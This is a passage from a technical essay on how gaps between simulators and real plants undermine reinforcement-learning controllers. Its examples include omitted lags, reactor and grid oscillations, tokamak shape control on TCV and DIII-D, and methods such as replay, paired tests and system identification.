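The cause is a delay in the correction. For swings of about 6.5 cycles per second, the part of the plant that the simulator includes delays the response by a quarter of a cycle, and the two omitted lags add another quarter. The correction therefore arrives half a cycle late, when the output has already reversed, and pushes it further in the wrong direction. At a loop gain above 84, each push adds more to the swing than the swing has lost, so the swings grow.

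In the equations, the swings grow forever, but in a physical plant something eventually limits them. A nonlinear model of boiling-water reactors, described in a document in the NRC's files, predicts power oscillations that stay bounded but can still be very large.

Adjusting the simulator's two numbers would not have exposed the problem, because the simulated loop is stable at every gain whatever positive values replace the 100 and the 1. If the simulator had included the lags but set them to 0.020 seconds instead of 0.025, it would have had a wrong parameter rather than a missing variable, and the apparent gain limit would have been 104 instead of 84. A gain of 100 would still have failed on the plant, but it would also have caused long-lasting oscillations in the simulator, so training could have steered the controller away from it.

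Omissions like this are common because a model is typically accurate for slow changes and less accurate for fast ones, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. A high gain makes the control loop respond to fast changes, so the loop depends on the model where it is least likely to be right.

Comparing open-loop responses can also exaggerate the difference between two plants. Without feedback, the output of the plant 100/(s−1) grows without limit, so its response looks nothing like the simulator's. Under unit feedback, the two responses are almost identical. The ν-gap, which control engineers use to measure the distance between plants, takes feedback into account and runs from 0 to 1. JuliaControl computes a ν-gap of 0.02 between the simulator and this unstable plant, and 0.89 between the simulator and the plant with the lags.

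A controller that stabilises the simulator with a margin m, calculated on the same scale as the ν-gap, is guaranteed to stabilise every plant whose ν-gap from the simulator is less than m. For unit feedback, m is 0.71, which covers the runaway plant but not the one with the lags. Cutting the controller's gain to 0.2 and counting it as part of the plant reduces the distance to the lagged plant to 0.52, so the guarantee covers that plant too. But an engineer who is unaware of the lags does not know this distance.

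### Why a reward for speed finds the dangerous gain

A cautious engineer might have chosen a gain of 20 and never noticed the lags. But if the reward is for speed alone, training will keep raising the gain until something else limits it, because in the simulator a higher gain makes the error smaller at every moment after a change of target. If the policy issues 1,000 commands a second, the simulated loop becomes unstable only at a gain of about 2,000.

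| Loop gain | Simulator: error accumulated in the first second | Plant: size of each swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.093 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.039 | 48% |
| 84 | 0.023 | about 100% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 123% |
| 200 | 0.010 | 250% |

(For a change of target from 0 to 1.)

The simulated score improves all the way down the table, with nothing to mark the point at which the plant becomes unstable.

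Designers usually penalise large commands as well, and then a best gain exists. Suppose the task is to bring the output back to zero after a disturbance, and the reward subtracts the square of the output plus the square of the command at every moment. A standard calculation, the linear-quadratic regulator, shows that the best policy in the simulator is proportional feedback with a loop gain of 99. That policy is unstable on the plant. Quadrupling the penalty on commands lowers the best gain to 49, and the resulting policy is stable on the plant. Both policies work well in the simulator, so the designer would need luck or some knowledge of the lags to choose the safe penalty.

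Wear can destabilize a policy that initially works. If the two lags are 0.010 seconds each when the plant is new, the limit on the gain is 204, and a policy with a gain of 100 passes its tests. The same policy becomes unstable once wear increases the lags to about 0.021 seconds each.

### Working out a hidden variable from past readings

A controller can sometimes make up for a missing sensor by using its past commands and readings. Aljalbout and colleagues describe this as updating a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the plant. Xenon is a good candidate for this approach because the amount in a reactor depends largely on the reactor's power over the last couple of days. A controller with a record of that power can calculate the amount reasonably well, but it can't do so from the present power alone.

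In general, history can reveal a hidden variable only if its possible values would have led to different readings under the commands that the policy actually gave. Take the plant from the previous section that multiplies a deviation x by 1.05 at each step, and let θ be the unknown strength of its actuator, 1 if it matches the simulator and 0.4 if it is weak. Then

next x = 1.05x + θu + noise

and the policy can estimate θ by subtracting 1.05x from the next reading and dividing by u. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the command is 0.1, a single step gives θ to within about 0.2, which is usually enough to tell 1 from 0.4. If the command is only 0.001, the uncertainty is 20, and the policy needs about 10,000 steps to do as well. Near the target, where commands are small, a weak actuator can therefore go unnoticed until a large disturbance arrives.

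Two hidden variables can also affect the readings in the same way. If a steady outside force d pushes on the plant, the readings depend on θu + d, so under a constant command a weak actuator can give the same readings as a strong one working against a force. Varying the command distinguishes the two cases, but on hazardous equipment, moving the plant to learn about it carries its own risk.

A policy has to receive the information early enough to act on it. With the omitted lags, the swings double about every half-second, so a policy has several cycles to detect them and lower its gain. With the tallest TCV plasma, it has less than a millisecond to respond.

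A controller also needs enough sensors. A blackout hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before it because the grid had too few instruments tracking its voltage waves. If investigators could not do this afterwards from the records, a controller could hardly have done it at the time.

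A policy must also be able to use the information it receives, and the TCV policies had no memory, so they could not draw on past readings. Memory helps only if the hidden variable also varies during training, because otherwise training doesn't teach the network to recognize that variable's effects. Xu and Tran cite successful transfers in which researchers varied a crude simulator during training and gave the policy a recurrent network, which has memory, so that it could infer the dynamics.

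### When an omission becomes a hazard

Most omissions do no harm. For an omission to cause a hazardous failure, four things have to be true together:

1. The variable affects the plant in a way that matters to the task.
2. In operation, it takes values that training did not cover.
3. The policy can neither infer the variable nor correct for its effects by feedback.
4. The resulting error reaches a dangerous state before anything stops it.

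If an engineer can show that any one of these is false, the omission is harmless, at least by this route.

In the pendulum experiment, Xu and Tran ranked the detailed model's 12 parameters by how strongly each affected the motion under each policy. The damping at the hinge and the motor's inertia ranked at or near the bottom for both policies, so leaving them out probably did no harm. The damping at the cart ranked ninth for the policy trained with it but fifth for the policy trained without it. An engineer therefore cannot rule out a variable permanently, because it may affect the motion more under a new policy.

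The second premise did not hold at LaSalle while the reactor stayed in its normal operating range. Before the pumps tripped, it was running steadily at 84% power with 76% of its rated flow. The licensing calculation was no more reliable then, but its error did no harm because the instability appears when flow is low and power is comparatively high. Operators can deliberately keep a plant out of that region. In 1984 General Electric had recommended inserting control rods immediately after a pump trip to reduce power. LaSalle had not adopted this advice because its low calculated decay ratio made the margin look large. Such rules also have to work in practice. The NRC issued a bulletin on power oscillations after LaSalle, but its *Inspection Report 50-397/92-30* describes an apparently similar event at a reactor in Washington state in August 1992.

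Ordinary feedback can make the third premise false even if the policy neither knows about the omitted lags nor infers them. At a loop gain of 20, the plant with those lags is stable, and JuliaControl gives it a phase margin of 47 degrees. It could therefore tolerate roughly another 0.05 seconds of delay, about as much as the two lags add in total.

Feedback that corrects one measured quantity can also make another worse. In the half-hour before the Iberian blackout, operators tried to damp two periods of oscillation, and their measures inadvertently raised the voltage across the network, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*. At LaSalle, operators tried to restart a pump because more flow should have steadied the core, but the attempt failed because the plant did not meet the conditions for a restart. The NRC (1988) later warned that restarting the pumps after a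 loss of feedwater heating could increase the reactivity, the tendency of the reaction to speed up, while the power was already oscillating. A policy that had learned this remedy in a simulator without the reactivity effect might have tried it much faster than the operators did.

The LaSalle event ended safely because the fourth premise was false. About seven minutes after the pumps tripped, the operators were preparing to shut the reactor down by hand when the neutron flux crossed 118% and the protection system shut it down automatically. By then the swings were at least 100% of full power from peak to trough, but the fuel stayed within its thermal and mechanical limits. The Texas grid also survived its loss of generation in 2022, but NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* says the loss nearly exceeded the criteria for what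 the grid must withstand.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes the blackout in Spain and Portugal to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* recounts that automatic systems disconnected customers as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the problem was excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little power, but it tends to raise the voltage.

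An engineer can test the first three premises directly only for variables that somebody has thought of. The fourth is different because a limit on reactor power works whatever caused the power to rise. Safeguards lose that advantage if they are based on the same model as the controller. According to an NRC account of LaSalle, operators had little guidance or training in detecting and responding to the oscillations because the analyses had predicted that they would not occur. The automatic trip at 118% did not depend on that prediction.

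## Plasma pressure and the shape controllers of two tokamaks

Learned policies have controlled plasmas in TCV and in DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, though they did not run the reactors and power grids in the previous examples. The teams on both machines trained their policies on simulators that simplified the plasma's pressure, then ran the policies on real plasmas whose pressure changed.

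A ring of plasma tends to expand outwards, more strongly at higher pressure. Magnetic fields from the surrounding coils hold it in. If heating raises the pressure while the coil currents stay the same, the centre of the plasma moves outwards, an effect called the Shafranov shift. The policies on both machines received only magnetic and electric-current readings, so they could respond to pressure only through its effect on the magnetic field.

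The edge of a plasma can rest against the wall, or the coils can pull it clear by creating an X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself. Exhaust flows from the X-point to a chosen part of the vessel. Strong heating can put a plasma into H-mode, in which it holds its heat better.

### TCV: one pressure per episode

Degrave and colleagues used a simulator called FGE. It calculates the currents that the coil voltages drive in the coils and the vessel, then finds a plasma shape in which the magnetic forces balance the pressure. It treats the plasma's current as a single circuit with one resistance. It describes the plasma's interior with two numbers. One is a version of beta, which represents the pressure, and the other is the safety factor at the centre, which determines how sharply the current peaks there.

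At the start of each episode, the team drew new values for the resistance and these two numbers from ranges based on past TCV experiments, then kept them fixed until the episode ended. TCV cannot measure these values directly, so the policy did not receive them and had to learn commands that worked for every combination.

The team also modelled the sensors and power supplies that connect the policy to the plasma. Using TCV data, they gave the sensors a delay and random noise, and the power supplies a delay and a constant voltage offset. They also gave the power supplies a further offset that changed at random between episodes. Without the delays, training could have produced a controller with a gain too high for the real plant, as in the small control system with two omitted lags.

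Some faults were too difficult to model well, so the team trained the policy to avoid them, an approach they call learned-region avoidance. When the current in a TCV coil changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage, the power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for some time. The team gave the policy less reward when coil currents were near zero, and it learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero, which kept the supplies from getting stuck on the real machine. They used similar penalties, and rules that ended the episode, to keep the policy out of plasma conditions that FGE represents poorly.

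Avoiding a region where the simulator is inaccurate is often easier than modelling it accurately, and the errors there don't matter as long as the real plant stays out too. But the designers have to know which regions to avoid. They also have to rely on behaviour learned in the simulator to keep the real plant out, and a disturbance could still push it in.

On TCV, a conventional controller created each plasma and handed control to the policy. In the basic test, this happened after 87 milliseconds. The policy raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes (kA), made the plasma taller, moved it by 10 cm and created an X-point. It then undid these changes and reduced the current to 70 kA. The researchers had not adjusted the policy after simulation, so this was a zero-shot transfer. They considered 5 kA a reasonable target for the error in current and 2 cm for the error in shape.

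| Plasma on TCV | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Very tall | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Heated, in a shape proposed for the large ITER tokamak | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reversed D shape (negative triangularity) | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake (two X-points close together) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

(Root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large deviations.)

All five plasmas met the aims, and the basic sequence met them easily. The shape errors are approximate because the team reconstructed the plasma's boundary afterwards from magnetic readings, a method that typically agrees with camera images to within about 1 cm. The results are therefore good evidence that the policies kept the shape within about 2 cm, but weak evidence that one shape was easier to control than another.

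The experiment with a heated plasma is the most relevant to pressure. The researchers first ran the policy without heating, then repeated the experiment with a beam of fast neutral atoms to heat the plasma. The two runs were similar until the heating began. The beam then put the plasma into H-mode and beta rose to 1.12, but the current and shape stayed close to their targets. No simulated episode had included a change in pressure. In this shot at least, training at many fixed pressures was enough for the policy to handle a rising one.

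### When better simulated scores stopped helping

Some quantities on TCV, such as the plasma's height relative to its width, settled slightly off target. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a significant bias of this kind in the plasma current. The policy had no memory, so it could not add up past errors as a PID controller's integral term does. A recurrent network could learn to do this, but it might also learn peculiarities of the simulator.

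Tracey and colleagues therefore calculated the average error in the plasma current since the start of the run and gave it to the network as an extra input:

average error at step t = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ)/t

In simulation, this considerably reduced the bias in the current over three training runs, while the shape errors rose slightly. The average keeps the input within a convenient range but is weaker than a true integral. If a constant error persists, an integral keeps growing and pushes the controller until the error is gone, whereas the average settles at the value of the error, so the network still has to learn how strongly to respond. The evidence for this input comes from simulation, because none of the TCV results in the paper isolates its effect.

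The team tested a stricter reward on TCV. The original reward reached its maximum for any shape error up to 0.5 cm, while the stricter one did so only when the error was zero. Each policy had to hold a simple plasma steady for one second, and the team reports one TCV shot per policy.

| Policy | Shape error in simulator (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) | Difference (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before this work | 0.69 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
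| Updated training software | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The updated software helped both in simulation and on the real tokamak. The stricter reward then halved the simulated error but increased the real one by about a quarter. This would be expected if training had started to exploit details of the simulator, although a difference of 0.16 cm between two single shots could also be chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest another explanation: the plasma's resistance that day was near the edge of the range used in training, and the policy trained with the stricter reward may have tolerated this less well. That policy's error started low and grew during the shot, which is consistent with the effects of a mismatch building up over time.

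A more serious failure occurred with a snowflake plasma. A reward that put more weight on the X-points reduced their average position error from 3.46 to 0.27 cm in simulation and from 3.66 to 1.74 cm on TCV, although the 1.74 cm figure covers only the period when the plasma was under control. The policy brought the two X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.7 cm apart as intended. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically, the boundary switched back and forth between the X-points, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover.

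Degrave and colleagues had already warned that penalising disruptions in training does not guarantee that a policy will avoid them. They recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions.

Tracey and colleagues also tested a training shortcut that could have widened the gap. FGE took around two seconds per control step on one processor core, so an episode of 10,000 steps took about five hours. They split the task into shorter pieces and ran these in separate copies of the simulator, which cut the training time needed to reach a score of 96 out of 100 from 40 hours to about 10. But each piece began with freshly calculated coil currents, so a policy could have learned to drive the currents towards their limits because the next piece would reset them. To prevent this, the researchers kept some copies running the full task. A shot on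 TCV showed no sign of the problem.

### DIII-D: plasmas that cooled during training

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) report the first use of reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D. Their simulator, NSFsim, also calculates how heat and particles move through the plasma, so the pressure can change during an episode. The policy directly commands the choppers, the electronics that set the voltage on each coil, so the simulator includes a model of them.

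On the machine, the policy reads magnetic sensors and coil currents and issues 18 commands every 250 microseconds, whereas in training it acted only once a millisecond. The conventional controller on DIII-D first reconstructs the plasma's boundary from the magnetic readings and then corrects the boundary's position. The learned policy computes its commands directly from the readings.

Its critic had privileged information, meaning data that the simulator can supply but the real controller will not have. The critic received noise-free sensor readings, the exact positions of the boundary, centre and X-points, and their rates of change. The policy received only noisy readings. In simulation, policies trained about twice as fast with the privileged critic and reached a higher reward. The extra data still describes the simulated plasma, so it helps the policy learn the simulator's physics but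 cannot correct errors in that physics.

The first controllers, labelled RL24, began each training episode with a random temperature at the plasma's centre, between about 12 and 58 million degrees. In *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper on the same tests, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues describe the starting ranges as wider than DIII-D's usual operating conditions. But to save computation, the researchers left out the neutral beams that heat the real plasma. The simulated plasma received heat only from its own current, and it cooled during every episode. The RL24 controllers therefore practised on hot plasmas only briefly, before the plasmas cooled.

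After a half-second trial, the team ran one of these policies in shot 201382 for three seconds, three times the length of a training episode. The heating was stronger than in the reference discharge, the past experiment that supplied the target shape. The policy kept the centre of the plasma on target, but the plasma's outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to higher pressure and total coil currents about 15% lower, which together let the plasma expand.

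The policy performed better in the same shot when the researchers switched off a conventional circuit running at 20 kHz. This circuit had helped to hold the plasma's vertical position for the first second, and control was no worse without it for the remaining two seconds.

The reference discharge for the second RL24 policy had only short bursts of heating, at 2 megawatts. On DIII-D, the policy had to control an H-mode plasma under continuous heating of 7.5 megawatts. It kept control, but its errors were larger until the heating stopped. Across the RL24 tests, the errors in shape and centre position stayed below 2 cm when normalised beta was below about 0.5 to 0.7, and grew as beta rose. They were smallest with no beam heating, the condition closest to training.

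### Holding the pressure constant

For the next controllers, RL25, the team changed how the simulator handled pressure. They took temperature and density profiles from real experiments, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4 at the start of each episode, and then held them constant, so the policy could now practise on a high-pressure plasma for the whole episode. Essentially the same scheme had worked on TCV.

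On DIII-D, the RL25 policies kept the boundary within 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm. Changes in beam power and injections of frozen fuel pellets no longer visibly moved the centre, and the errors did not grow with beta over the range tested.

RL25 also had a different reference discharge and more training data than RL24, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the change in how pressure was treated. RL25's starting states included 2,230 plasma states from 14 discharges, compared with 119 from five discharges for one RL24 policy and 1,898 from nine for the other. The change in the treatment of pressure is still the most likely cause of the improvement, because it was the response to pressure that improved. More sensors cannot be the reason, because the RL25 policies used only 78 and 69 magnetic sensors, while the RL24 policies used 94.

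In their abstract, Subbotin and colleagues say the simulator's ability to reproduce changes in temperature and pressure appears essential to control quality, but their results support a narrower claim. RL25, which trained on a plasma whose pressure did not evolve, did better than RL24, which trained on one whose pressure did. For holding a steady shape, long periods at high pressure during training seem to have mattered more than realistic changes. Training with a full model of heating might work better than either approach.

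The four premises for a hazardous failure help explain why shot 201382 went wrong and why it ended safely. Pressure clearly affected the task, so the first premise held. The second, that the variable takes values training did not cover, is harder to judge. The pressure was probably within the range of RL24's starting conditions, but its training had not included a plasma that stayed at that pressure, and a list of minimum and maximum values would not have shown this gap.

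The third premise was only partly true, because feedback kept the centre in place but did not hold the outer boundary. The magnetic readings probably contained enough information to correct the boundary too, since RL25 did so with fewer sensors and a policy of the same general design. RL24 had not learned the right response. The fourth premise was false, because the plasma was not lost when the boundary moved towards the wall, and the policy kept control until the end of the shot.

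Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future power plant could treat any departure from the training conditions as a failure and activate its protection systems. Shot 201382 shows that those conditions can be hard to define. A monitor that compared the pressure with RL24's starting range might not have reacted, because it would also have needed to track how long the pressure stayed high.

### The X-point error that remained

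The RL25 policies typically placed the X-point within 0.4 cm of its target horizontally but missed by about 4 cm vertically. The errors clustered around one value, which suggests a persistent mismatch rather than random disturbances. Subbotin and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute the error to the current near the plasma's edge. The X-point sits where the magnetic fields of the plasma and the coils balance, so its position depends heavily on how that current is distributed, and the training did not control this distribution.

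Pressure is a less likely cause, because a graph in the paper shows almost no change in the X-point error as beta rises. The conference paper includes the same graph, but Subbotin and colleagues contradict it in their conclusion, where they state that RL24's X-point errors increased with beta. If the graph is right, the new treatment of pressure fixed one omission but not another.

A 4 cm error did not endanger these plasmas. It could matter more on a machine with a powerful exhaust, because the X-point's position determines which part of the wall receives the heat.

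### How far the DIII-D results go

Subbotin and colleagues claim in their abstract that the controllers reached their targets "from the first discharge without additional tuning or modifications". This seems true of each network, since they report no changes to a policy's weights after training. It is less true of the project as a whole, because RL24 had errors that grew with pressure, and by the next test session the team had changed the training in a way that addressed them. The order of events suggests that tests on the real machine helped to improve the simulation, even though no policy trained on the machine. An operator who can't risk a shot like 201382 would have had to foresee the problem before running the controller.

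The policies also controlled only part of each discharge, taking over in the steady phase after a conventional system had created the plasma and brought it close to the target shape. The team often used the last part of a discharge to avoid disturbing other experiments. These tests therefore provide no evidence about starting a plasma, and little about large changes of shape.

The error statistics for RL25 cover only about 1.1 seconds of plasma, taken from the last 100 milliseconds of control in each of 11 shots with the same target. The team chose this window to exclude the disturbance at handover, which is reasonable for measuring steady accuracy but leaves out the moments when control may be hardest. Both RL25 policies ran on a single experimental day, so the results provide little evidence of how they would perform as the machine gradually changes.

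Seven of the paper's 12 authors, including the lead author, work for Next Step Fusion, a Luxembourg company that is developing plasma control systems. The company and the United States Department of Energy each paid for part of the work. In an undated interview with NS Energy, a trade publication, the company's executives said they had agreed to try the technology on other tokamaks and expected training for each new machine to take a few weeks. By then they had run nine discharges on DIII-D. The chief executive, Aleksei Zolotarev, declined to claim a specific performance improvement before peer review.

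Company staff also helped write the published check on their simulator, *Validation of NSFsim as a Grad-Shafranov equilibrium solver at DIII-D* (Clark, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2025). Its title refers to the equilibrium calculation, the balance of forces that sets the plasma's shape. RL24's trouble came from the treatment of heating over time, which a check of that balance might not reveal. This does not make the measurements wrong, and the authors published the RL24 errors themselves, but no independent team has yet repeated the tests.

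A journal version followed in January 2026, in *Nuclear Fusion*. Its title describes the result as "static magnetic control", which fits the experiments well.

### Later tests on DIII-D

Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) then tested moving targets in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*. The team, also led by Next Step Fusion, trained a policy on 120 shapes from past DIII-D experiments and changed the target every quarter of a second. In each training episode they also disabled about 30% of the magnetic sensors, chosen at random, because sensors on the real machine often fail. On DIII-D, the policy moved the X-point by 5 cm during one shot and held the plasma's centre at different positions in two shots.

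The X-point error appeared again in shot 205576, where it averaged 6.9 cm, compared with 1.0 cm in NSFsim and 2.8 cm in GSevolve, a separate simulator. The average boundary error was smaller on the machine, at 3.4 cm, than in the simulators, at 4.0 and 4.5 cm. A single score for the whole shape could therefore have hidden the largest discrepancy. In the second shot, the X-point error was 2.8 cm for one target and 4.2 cm for the next.

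Sorokin and colleagues offer a different explanation from the 2025 paper's. They suspect that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings have a constant offset. Engineers have calibrated the conventional reconstruction software to allow for it, but a policy that skips the reconstruction doesn't get this correction. If they are right, skipping the reconstruction, which makes the learned controller simpler, also exposes it to an error that the conventional controller avoids.

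The conventional controller was also more accurate overall in this test. For the same target in GSevolve, its average boundary error was 1.9 cm, compared with 4.5 cm for the learned policy. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller for that operating point. The authors consider the learned policy's advantage to be its tolerance of missing sensors.

Researchers have reported learned magnetic control on EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U as well as TCV and DIII-D, according to *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* by Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026). In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Magnetic Control*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that a policy trained on a model learned from data followed its targets on HL-3 for 100 milliseconds. Adishchev and colleagues, who also work for Next Step Fusion, trained a policy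 to raise the current and change the plasma's shape on EAST, but tested it only in simulation. It kept the plasma in the intended configuration to the end in 58% of 1,024 runs.

Fixing DIII-D's X-point error would require better plasma physics in the simulator if the cause is an unrealistic edge current, but only a correction to the readings if the cause is a sensor offset. Engineers could start to distinguish the two causes without running another discharge, by comparing the readings from these shots with those the simulator predicts for the same plasma and coil currents.

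## Measuring the simulator's error and correcting it with real data

Replaying a past run is usually the cheapest way to estimate a simulator's error. An engineer starts the simulator in a state the plant was once in, feeds it the commands the plant received, and compares its predictions with the plant's recorded readings. To replay a discharge from the DIII-D tokamak, for example, the engineer would give the simulator the coil currents used in that discharge. Replay adds no risk because nobody has to run the plant again.

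On an unstable plant, small prediction errors build up, so a long replay will match the real data very poorly even if the simulator is good. Engineers often restart the simulator from the measured state every few steps to avoid this. But slow errors barely show up in short replays. RL24's simulator left out beam heating, which changed the plasma over a second, so a replay of a few milliseconds would hardly have shown the error.

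A more serious weakness is that replay tests the simulator only on commands that somebody has already given. Suppose the real plant follows

next x = 1.05x + u

and its old controller always commanded u = −0.10x. In the records, each deviation shrinks to 0.95 of its previous size. Now take a simulator that follows

next x = 1.00x + 0.5u

The simulator lacks the plant's instability and models the actuator at half its real strength. Under the old controller's commands, these two mistakes cancel and the simulator predicts 0.95x, the same as the real plant, so a step-by-step replay shows no error.

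A designer then uses this simulator to develop a gentler policy, u = −0.04x, which should cause less wear. Under this policy, each deviation shrinks to 0.98 of its size in the simulator but grows by a factor of 1.01 on the plant. More data from the old controller would not have helped, because that controller always issued the same command at a given deviation. The new policy's commands do not appear in the records, so the coverage constant κ is infinite.

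### Running the same controller in both

A paired test runs the same policy on the plant and in the simulator under conditions as similar as possible. It measures the performance gap directly, including the feedback loop's effect on the simulator's errors.

*Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) measured the gap between simulation and reality for an octorotor, a drone with eight propellers and a weight of about 10 kg. A conventional controller flew it along straight lines between waypoints. Every half-second, a learned policy could change the target velocity by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction to counteract wind. The team trained the policy in simulation with varying winds and noisy readings, then made five real flights.

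To recreate those flights in the simulator, the researchers needed to estimate the wind. They had let the drone hold its altitude without correcting its horizontal position, and used its average drift as the estimate. They then added simulated turbulence.

| Route | Flights | Mean deviation (m) | Largest deviation (m) | Time over 2 m off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-shaped | Real | 1.18 | 4.62 | 15.9% |
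| E-shaped | Simulated | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Longer, with complex turns | Real | 1.29 | 4.99 | 20.7% |
| Longer, with complex turns | Simulated | 0.54 | 2.04 | 0.2% |

(The E-shaped rows average four real and two simulated flights.)

The mean deviation was about 2.4 times as large in reality as in the simulator, an increase of about 140%, although the figure in the abstract is around 100%. Coursey and colleagues consider the gap tolerable for many uses because no flight went more than 5 metres off course. On the longer route, however, the drone came within about a centimetre of that limit, and the limit in the simulator had been 2 metres.

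The real and simulated flights did not line up moment by moment, so the team compared the distribution of each measurement over a whole flight. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for completely different ones. Most positions and velocities matched well, but the drone's heading did not, because the simulated drone always faced the same way while the real autopilot turned the drone towards each waypoint. A network trained to reconstruct simulated measurements made its largest errors when the real drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one.

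The heading is a plausible cause of the larger deviations, but the team had not yet tested it by flying with a fixed heading. The real autopilot also used different low-level control software from the simulator, and an error in the wind estimate would look like an error in the simulator. All five flights used the learned policy, so they cannot show whether the conventional controller alone would have had a similar gap.

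A more basic drawback of paired tests is that engineers must run the new policy on the hazardous plant before the test yields any evidence about it. They can instead run the old controller in the simulator and compare the result with that controller's past performance on the plant. This test includes feedback and adds no risk, but the wrong simulator in the example above would pass it too.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

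Sensitivity analysis requires no plant runs. The engineer changes the simulator's assumptions and calculates how much the controlled system's behaviour changes. Parameters with a large effect need careful measurement, but the others can probably stay approximate.

Xu and Tran ranked the parameters of their pendulum by calculating how fast each state changes with each parameter, then multiplying by the parameter's value. The result approximates the effect of a proportional change, so they could compare a mass with a friction coefficient. For smooth equations, they calculated the slopes by adding a tiny imaginary number, ih, to a parameter p:

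f(p + ih) ≈ f(p) + ih·f′(p)

The imaginary part divided by h is the slope, f′(p). The usual method runs the model at two nearby values and subtracts one result from the other, which loses precision when the two results are almost equal. The imaginary-part method avoids the subtraction and ran up to five times as fast as automatic differentiation, a standard software method. It is unreliable for many neural networks, including the pendulum policies, because their outputs have kinks where the slope jumps.

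Besides cart damping, the analysis identified a motor constant supplied by the manufacturer as a possible cause. The constant ranked second of 12 for the policy trained on the simplified model, but fifth for the policy trained on the detailed one. A small error on the data sheet could therefore have affected the first policy more.

Slopes describe the effects of small changes and can miss those of large ones. A pendulum with no damping never comes to rest, even though the damping parameters had so little effect in the first second without a controller that leaving them out seemed justified. A similar problem arises in the small control system, where feedback multiplies each deviation by 1.05 − 0.10θ and θ is the actuator's strength. A 10% loss of strength only changes the multiplier from 0.95 to 0.96, but the loop becomes unstable when θ falls below 0.5. The slope is the same at every θ,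 so it doesn't show where this happens.

To find such boundaries, an engineer has to try large changes. Xu and Tran varied the pendulum's starting position and speed widely, testing 80,979 starting states. The policy from the simplified model stabilised 33% of them in its own simulator but 20% in the detailed one, while the policy from the detailed model stabilised 57%. These percentages depend on the choice of starting states, because the researchers searched around states that had already worked. Even so, the test exposed a weakness that had looked minor in ordinary simulated runs.

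This worked because the researchers had a second, better model. Sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions built into a simulator, so it would not have found the two omitted lags in the earlier example.

### System identification, step by step

Measurements from the plant can help engineers correct a simulator they know is wrong. System identification has four main steps: choose the model's structure, excite the plant, fit the parameters, and check the result on fresh data. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025) applied all four to the motors of a small two-legged robot.

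The simulator's structure is its set of equations and unknown quantities. Kovalev and colleagues first considered using a neural network to predict the motor's torque. The network's predictions were approximately right, but they varied widely where it had little data, and collecting enough diverse data risked damaging the motor. They instead estimated three parameters already in the simulator: the inertia of the motor's moving parts, a constant friction, and a damping that grows with speed.

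Exciting a plant means making it move in ways that reveal the unknowns. The team took one motor out of the robot, fixed it to a table and attached a rod of known mass and inertia. They made the motor follow speeds built from random combinations of sine waves, up to its limit. They also reduced the gain of the motor's own position controller to 20, from the 40 to 80 used for walking, so that feedback would mask less of the motor's behaviour.

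To fit the simulator's parameters, they split the recordings into segments of four one-millisecond steps. The simulator started each segment from the measured state, and an algorithm adjusted the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the simulated and real motion. The simulator was differentiable, meaning that it could calculate how a change in each parameter would change the error, and the algorithm used this to choose the direction of each adjustment.

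They then tested the fitted model on recordings not used in the fitting. Its mean squared error was about one-eighth that of a model with no friction or damping. That baseline was easy to beat, and fitting had reduced the error over the short segments by only about 20% from the initial guess.

This check covers the pattern of the errors as well as their size. The remaining differences between measurement and prediction, called residuals, should look like sensor noise. If they jump after each change of command, the model probably lacks a delay or a lag. If they cluster around one value, as DIII-D's X-point errors did, the cause may be a constant offset. In either case, the engineer has to return to the first step and change the model's structure.

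A fitted model should also lead to a better controller. Kovalev and colleagues trained one walking policy with the fitted motors and another with the frictionless ones, then tested each on the robot in ten seven-second runs. The policy trained with fitted motors walked 1.64 metres in the intended direction and turned 27 degrees off course, while the other walked 1.12 metres and turned 109 degrees. Neither policy trained with randomised parameters, so the experiment does not show that identification works better than domain randomisation. For both policies, the team also manually halved the scale of the robot's rotation readings to allow for sensor noise that the motor model did not cover.

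### Parameters that no fit can separate

A parameter is identifiable if different values would produce different measurements in the experiment. If two sets of values would produce the same measurements, the algorithm may return either, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot gives a simple example. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, write its angular acceleration as

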